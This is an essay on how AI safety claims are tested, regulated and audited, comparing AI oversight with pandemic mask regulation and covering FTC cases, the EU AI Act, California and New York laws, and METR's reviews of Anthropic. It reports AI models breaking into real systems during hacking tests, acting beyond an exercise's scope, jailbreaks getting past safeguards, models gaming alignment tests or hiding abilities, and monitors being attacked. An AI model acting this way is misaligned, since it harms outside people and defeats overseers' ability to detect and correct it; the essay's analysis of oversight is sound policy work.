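The rule has other limits. It covers only objective claims, so it probably wouldn't apply to a developer that calls its model "responsible". It is also untested on system cards, which buyers read but developers may describe as technical reports rather than advertising. And the FTC seldom announces an investigation into a seller's evidence before finishing it. It used to run public "rounds", asking many companies that made the same claim for their evidence, but stopped in the 1980s because the rounds cost a lot and achieved little more than individual cases. That objection seems weaker for AI, because a round on the claim "outside experts tested this model" would require letters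 to only a handful of leading developers.

### The FTC's course in 2026

Under the Trump administration, the FTC has kept bringing cases over exaggerated AI claims. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the agency started more than a dozen in 2025 and that many of the recent cases involve claims made to other businesses. Companies that sell models to hospitals or banks therefore need evidence for their claims too. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, treats false statements about AI as securities fraud.

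The FTC has become less willing to act against a tool because of what its users might do with it. In 2024 it barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from selling a tool for generating customer reviews, reasoning that users could post fake ones. It set that order aside in December 2025, after the administration, in its AI Action Plan, told it to review orders that burden innovation. According to DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, the FTC did so because the original complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself deceived anyone or had reason to know that its users would.

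By the same reasoning, a developer does not deceive anyone merely by selling a model that could help a criminal build a weapon. If the developer had advertised that the model refuses to give such help, the FTC could challenge that claim, but the obvious way to comply would be to stop making it.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' answers. The proposal mainly concerns companies that do this for undisclosed ideological ends, but parts of it apply more widely (FTC, 2026). As DiResta describes it, a company is not necessarily deceptive if its system gives wrong answers, but it can be if it misrepresents how likely they are. A company may tell users that its system pursues aims they would not expect, but the notice has to be prominent enough to change their expectations, so fine print does not qualify. This would be a good standard for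 any AI label because, as with masks, a label can't protect people if nobody reads it.

Penalties have often been small. The FTC announced an $18 million judgment against Air AI, which had sold business opportunities with allegedly false promises of earnings and refunds. Because the defendants could not pay, the FTC agreed to suspend most of the judgment and collect $50,000. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two smaller firms to pay $930,000 in total. They had sold an "Active Listening" service that supposedly targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by smart devices. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and the firms were reselling email lists at a large markup.

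These cases show that the FTC can make a small company stop advertising a number it can't support. None of them was about a leading developer's claim that its model is safe, and a large developer could afford to fight over what its claim meant and whether its evidence was reasonable.

### Who reads the label?

Relabelling could work reasonably well for Workado's detector. Most of the harm comes from people who trust it, such as an editor who refuses to pay a writer because the tool flagged an article. If the editor learns that the tool misses nearly half of machine-written marketing text, and that nobody has shown how often it wrongly flags human writing, she will probably stop using it as proof. A writer could still use it to find sentences that sound mechanical, since a wrong answer there does little harm.

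There is as little evidence for this lesser use as there was for labeling the worst KN95s as face masks. The 53% result doesn't show that the tool gives good writing advice. Some of the original customers also have no use for a writing guide, and the order didn't require Workado to refund them.

The testable claim about weapons discussed earlier was that a model gives useful help with fewer than 2% of 500 requests. Suppose outside testers get useful help with 60 of them, or 12%. The developer could publish a correction saying that its model sometimes helps people make biological weapons. The claim would then be true, but the model would be as dangerous as before. It might be a little more dangerous, because criminals could learn from the correction which model to try.

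A new label makes a product safer only if the people who read it want to avoid the harm and can do so by using the product differently. A nurse with a bad mask was protecting herself, so she had good reason to read the label and act on it. If someone used an AI model to make a biological weapon, the attacker would see the model's label, but the victims never would.

Many AI products fall between these examples. A talking bear sold as safe for a four-year-old could be relabeled as a novelty for adults, but this would protect children only to the extent that parents heed the label. If a hospital learns that its summarizing software makes more errors than advertised, it can have doctors check every summary. The Texas settlement with Pieces relied on customers being able to use such information.

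The developer would have to restrict or withdraw the weapons model. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, a restriction can be much stronger than any label Health Canada could put on a box of masks. The developer can block whole subjects for the public and open them only to biologists whose identity and employer it has checked. If people have downloaded the weights, only the licence restricts how they use the model, and someone planning a murder is unlikely to follow it.

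### European powers to buy, test and withdraw

European regulators have stronger formal powers to restrict and withdraw products. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, the 2019 market surveillance regulation lets national authorities inspect premises without notice and buy samples without revealing who they are. They can order a company to fix a product, and they can ban its sale or have it recalled. They can also penalise a company that fails to act. If a product poses a serious risk, they can require a website to remove content about it or display a warning.

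The power to buy under a cover identity suits AI well. A national authority could sign up as an unknown toy business, as the consumer group PIRG did, and then act on what it found.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends these powers to AI systems. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, authorities can also demand the developer's documentation, the data used for training and testing, and in some circumstances the source code. Authorities can already investigate a hiring system, but most of the rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

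General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under the European Commission instead. Its powers run in roughly this order:

1. It asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or by other technical means.
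3. It can then require the developer to comply with the law, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information or refusing access for an evaluation. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, these powers are four months old, too new to have much of a record.

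The AI Act's rules on serious risks have one large advantage over the American approach, because they apply even without a false claim. An importer of detained masks could answer the FDA by claiming less, but a developer can't avoid the AI Act's rules that way. The Commission could act on a dangerous model even if the developer had published no safety figures, as Z.ai had published none for GLM-5.2's safeguards.

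### False statements in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 comes closest to a law specifically about AI safety claims. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). It applies to developers of the most powerful models and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

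California's SB 53 forbids "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about how they carry out their safety frameworks. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the sponsors softened these rules while the bill was in the legislature. They exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, and they lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, and the state's attorney general enforces the penalty, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

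A developer that honestly relied on a reasonable but mistaken test would therefore avoid a fine, which seems fair when the science of testing is so unsettled. Good faith does not protect an unreasonable claim, so a developer that announced a low risk after hardly any testing could still be fined. But $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The maximum fine under the AI Act would be at least €15 million.

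California's law does not require outside audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), large developers must disclose in their reports whether outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, and must send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk (Mayer Brown, 2025). The report must state whether the incident involved internal use. California officials can therefore learn about models that an inspector could not buy on the market, but the information comes mostly from the developers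 themselves.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. Testing could help show how autonomous the model was, but it could not settle what the framework meant. If the framework had listed each trigger and safeguard in a table, there would have been much less to dispute.

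New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring the two closer together, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general will be able to sue large developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Like California's law, the act doesn't require outside audits, so both states will rely heavily on incident reports, whistleblowers and outside critics to detect false statements.

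Federal officials may try to limit such laws. In its July proposal, the FTC argued that federal law overrides Colorado's AI law where the two conflict, because Colorado's law appears to force companies to alter their models' answers. That argument applies poorly to California's law, which requires companies to publish a risk assessment and not lie in it, but doesn't require them to change their models' answers.

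### Calling a model back

Withdrawing a hosted AI model can be faster and more complete than any mask recall. The provider can switch off one version and route every request to another the same day, without users having to read a recall notice or return a product.

Replacing a model quickly can remove the evidence, so a regulator should order the provider to keep the old weights, filters and instructions, much as the FTC ordered Workado to keep its test data. Withdrawing a model suddenly can also hurt customers who depend on it, such as a clinic whose software stops working in the middle of the day. If the danger is moderate, the provider could block the affected tasks first and give customers time to switch.

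The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A provider can recall a model that runs on its own servers, but not copies of the weights that people have downloaded, because those copies run on their computers without contacting the provider.

In January 2025, the Italian data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy. The authority was concerned about privacy, not safety. Anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run it on their own computer without sending the company any data. That solved the privacy problem, but a model that helped people make weapons would still be dangerous when run this way.

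A regulator can still ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove dangerous open weights, and ask cloud companies to stop offering the model. Many people use open-weight models through cloud companies because they lack the hardware to run a large model themselves, so this could cut off most ordinary users. It would not stop determined users, who can keep a copy on a disk and pass it on.

The stock of failing KN95 masks shrank as people threw them away, even where a recall failed. A model's weights don't wear out, and anyone with a copy can make more, although people may lose interest as better models appear. The last good chance to withdraw an open-weight model is therefore before its release. Regulators could reasonably ask for stronger evidence at that point than they would from a company that can still change its model later.

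A model used only inside a company has no customers to warn and can't be withdrawn from sale. The equivalent would be an order to stop using or training it. California's law gives officials regular reports on the risks of such models and lets the attorney general seek fines for false reports, but it doesn't let them order a company to switch a model off.

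## Auditing inside the company when outside testing is not enough

In its emergency testing, NIOSH tested the masks that people had mailed in. In its ordinary approval programme, NIOSH also wants to know whether the factory will keep making good masks, so it reviews the maker's quality controls and inspects the site. NIOSH warned on its results page that it had done neither for the imported masks.

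The Chinese manufacturer Shanghai Dasheng did very well in the emergency tests. Units of its DTC3X mask filtered between 97.85% and 100% of particles across ten reports. Dasheng has seven entries, based on 18 reports, in the part of NIOSH's list before the notice about counterfeits, and no unit in them filtered less than 97.85%.

In 2021 NIOSH nevertheless revoked every approval it had given the company. FDA's letter to health care providers, *Stop Using Certain N95 Respirators Manufactured by Shanghai Dasheng* (2021), lists 38 approval numbers and gives as the reason that Dasheng "did not implement, maintain, and control a quality management system". FDA told hospitals to stop using the company's N95s, including those sold under other brand names. The letter doesn't mention a failed filtration test.

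The DTC3X results came from masks that NIOSH had not approved, while the revocation covered approved N95s, so the good scores were for different products. But a buyer could easily have taken 18 clean reports as proof that the company was reliable.

A quality management system is the set of routines that keeps a factory's output consistent. Workers check filter material when it arrives, test samples from each lot, record where each lot went, and stop production when results start to get worse. Without those routines, good test results describe masks the factory has already made and give little reason to expect the same of the next lot. If a bad lot is sold, the factory may not know who bought it.

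Similarly, an AI developer's released models could pass every outside test while the developer has no reliable way to notice what its unreleased models are doing. An auditor can only find that out from inside the company.

### What an auditor can see from inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues make the general case for giving auditors more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an auditor sends requests and reads the answers. With white-box access, she can also examine the model's weights and activations and train it further. The paper adds what it calls outside-the-box access, which covers things like the training data, the code, internal documents and the company's own test results.

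A black-box tester finds a failure only if she happens to send a request that triggers it. A tester with the model's weights can calculate how each small change to a request would shift the model's answer, and use that to search for the trigger. She can also fine-tune the model to check whether it lacks an ability or only refuses to use it. If the developer says it has fixed a failure, she can check whether the cause is still there instead of retrying the old request.

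Outsiders have still refuted many claims with ordinary access, as CAISI and PIRG did. The argument for auditing inside the company is most convincing for claims that something is absent, such as a dangerous ability, because a tester who finds no sign of it may have asked the wrong questions.

Inside the company, the auditor can examine four kinds of evidence that no customer can reach:

| What she examines | What she can learn from it |
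|---|---|
| Unreleased models | What the company's most capable systems can do with their safeguards off |
| Training records | Whether the company trained a model on material resembling its safety tests |
| Safeguards and logs | Whether the monitoring catches misbehaviour, and what it has missed |
| Staff | How people apply the written rules, and where the company's own experts disagree |

Companies report results on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell from these results whether training merely taught the model to game the tests. The answers would look the same either way, but an auditor with the training data could look for near-copies of the test questions.

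The logs have already proved useful at Anthropic. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, in a set of transcripts the first search had missed. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering material to share with METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further case as serious.

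The fourth incident turned up before METR had examined anything. Preparing for an outside examination led the company to notice a gap in its own search, and a tester buying API access could not have prompted that discovery.

Safeguards can also be weaker than their descriptions suggest. METR says it has attacked the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor AI agents inside their own companies, to see whether misbehaviour could go undetected. Customers have no access to those systems.

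"Audited" could easily become as vague a word as "tested". To prevent that, *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four assurance levels for how thorough an audit was. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Current practice is far below the highest level. After reviewing an Anthropic report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

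### The October review: low risk, weak evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic in late 2026 are the most detailed public examples of such work. The first concerned misalignment. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, the company built its case on eight claims:

1. Its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
2. The expected harm from misalignment it knows about is low.
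3. Severe misalignment that affects a model everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the known or context-dependent kinds.
6. They are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the unnoticed, pervasive kind.
7. The company has considered the right threats.
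8. The risk that someone deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

None of these claims is like a mask's claim of 95% filtration. The third depends partly on how Anthropic trained the models, and the fifth and sixth on its internal monitoring, so outsiders with API access could do very little to check them.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. After hearing Anthropic's comments, the reviewers changed some wording and improved part of their method, but they changed none of their conclusions.

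Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But they reached that view mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

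A leaky mask is safe enough in an empty room. Similarly, if the risk is low only because the models are limited, the verdict no longer applies once the company trains a much more capable one. A reader who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know that.

METR had done something similar in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

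It found fairly ordinary faults in the report. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

### The November assessment and the factor of two

METR investigated that possibility next by placing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

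This was far more access than the October reviewers had, but it had limits. METR saw performance data for unreleased models, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not use those models or Anthropic's internal systems without restriction. Anthropic could also decline requests, according to *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026).

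METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than between March 2024 and October 2025. The answer depended on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
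| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls on the company's Slack, some put the speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long.

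An Associated Press story, carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. As with the mask that filtered 1%, the number is real but was reported without its conditions. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the evidence is much weaker for work where success is hard to define.

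Inside access mattered most for one sentence in Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less definite. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

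The estimate of 1.97 is below 2, but its uncertainty is much larger than the gap, so "not yet" told readers very little about which side of the line the company was on. The KN95s from Anhui Changli were a similarly close call. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a criticism nobody outside the company could have made from the public version.

Anthropic's safety policy uses the threshold as an early warning. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

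Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking the figure of two, but readers know where evidence is missing. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

### Government tests behind the counter

Government institutes have also tested versions of models that the public could not buy. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint test they had run on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases with public jailbreaks. Anthropic had released the model four weeks before the report appeared, so early customers used it without seeing those results.

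The British institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 went further because Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That is 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

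The institute published its own account in August without waiting for Anthropic's. In October both organisations published further analyses of what the model had done. Readers could therefore compare accounts of the same events from two organisations with different interests, which they cannot do when only one auditor has seen the evidence. But the institute cannot require companies to submit models, and Anthropic has since declined to submit some.

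### Who can dismiss the auditor?

The FDA stopped accepting test reports in 2020 because the maker or importer had submitted them and nobody independent had checked the samples. METR's position at Anthropic is better than that of those laboratories in some ways and no better in others:

| | NIOSH's ordinary approval | The discarded test reports | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The law | Maker or importer | Anthropic |
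| Who pays? | The maker, in set fees | Usually maker or importer | Donors, with free use of AI from Anthropic |
| Can the company drop the auditor? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides what to publish? | NIOSH | Maker or importer | METR, subject to redactions |

Who pays an auditor probably matters less than whether the company can replace it. Respirator makers pay NIOSH for approval, but they can't switch to a more lenient agency. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but Anthropic can still replace it.

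*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. It shares a research centre with some of those people and accepts free tokens worth real money. Ten million dollars of its recent funding came through a RAND programme supported by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money to reach METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

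These ties would disqualify many financial auditors. But METR called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate" and told readers how much had been redacted, which an evaluator eager to please the company would be unlikely to do. The published reviews are good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic's reasoning.

They are weaker evidence about what would happen in a serious dispute, because METR agreed with Anthropic in May, October and November that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen how the company would treat an embedded evaluator who concluded that the risk was high and that training should stop. Gyges is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement.

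Anthropic changed its terms for outside evaluators in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced employee-like access for a METR team and promised that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, workspace and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and that Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis.

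That is a clear improvement on the October review, which Anthropic could have suppressed entirely. But the company could still dismiss the auditors and end the audit by taking back six laptops. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. Several auditors are harder to silence than one, as long as the company can't give the most access to the most lenient one.

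### Too few people

In 2020, NIOSH could start testing masks within days because it already employed people who tested respirators. In April 2025 the US health department began laying off most of NIOSH's staff, including people at the laboratory that approves respirators, and work on new approvals stalled. The department reversed many of the layoffs, starting that May.

A legal duty to inspect has little effect if the government doesn't pay for inspectors. Respirators with existing approvals stayed on sale during the disruption, but a maker could let its quality controls lapse, as Dasheng did, and keep its approval because no inspector had visited.

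There are even fewer AI evaluators. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR has run pilot risk assessments with five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If it placed six people in each, as it has at Anthropic, it would have about five left for all its other work.

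For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. Covering four companies in a month leaves little time to follow up anything odd.

There are also too many records for a small team to read. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, chosen at random, and finds no break-in. By the rule of three, up to about 0.1% of the transcripts, or 481,000, could still contain one. Random reading is therefore a poor way to find four incidents. The auditor needs an automated search, and Anthropic used Claude for the second stage of its search. An auditor could plant transcripts of known incidents among the rest and count how many the search catches, just as testers can measure their skill on a model they know to be unsafe.

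### Should audits be compulsory?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed writing much of this into law. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next.

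The bank comparison suits the November plan better than the September one. A bank can't expel a supervisor who reaches an unwelcome conclusion, and the supervisor's agency can punish the bank. Writing about the September version, Gyges objected that companies can opt out of voluntary oversight whenever they like. A law could remove that objection if a public body assigned the evaluators, but it would help much less if each company still picked its own.

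Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which a company helps write rules that suit it and burden its competitors. Anthropic would start with an advantage, since it already has outsiders in its offices and staff who write long risk reports. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training, which a company would be unlikely to seek if it only wanted to hold back its rivals. Legislators could reduce the advantage by exempting small developers, as California's law does from its heaviest requirements, and by keeping the largest companies from choosing the standards.

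Any outsider who sees a company's training methods or weights could leak them to a competitor or a foreign government. Casper and colleagues say auditors can work on the company's own machines without taking copies, under contracts with penalties for leaks. Anthropic's arrangement with METR already works partly this way. These measures protect secrets during the audit, but they don't settle how much the public may read afterwards, as the November redactions showed. A second auditor, or a government office with the right clearances, could read the full evidence and state publicly whether it supports the first auditor's conclusions.

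Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. Half a year of one person's work is a trivial expense for a company of Anthropic's size, even after adding the hours its own staff spend answering questions. Delay could cost far more, since an eleven-week audit that began when a model was finished would hold up its release. Embedded evaluators can shorten the delay by working while the company is still training the model, which is a good reason to prefer them to evaluators who visit at the end.

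Cotra, who has also written for METR, has a more basic worry. She supports a role for outside evaluators but thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make standardised claims about risk and nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An official auditor could therefore make a guess seem authoritative.

This is a fair description of the October review, which expressed doubt that its methods would detect a higher risk. But auditors can check many things without a settled science of misalignment. METR caught a miscounted survey answer and a public statement that was more confident than the private one. An inspector could confirm that a company kept its promised 14-day wait, or that its monitoring was switched on. A law could start by requiring auditors to check facts like these and to label their other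 findings as judgement.

Auditing inside an AI company would also need a penalty for failing. American employers had to buy approved respirators, so when Dasheng lost 38 approvals, it lost access to that market. When METR judges a risk report inadequate, Anthropic can keep training and selling its models.
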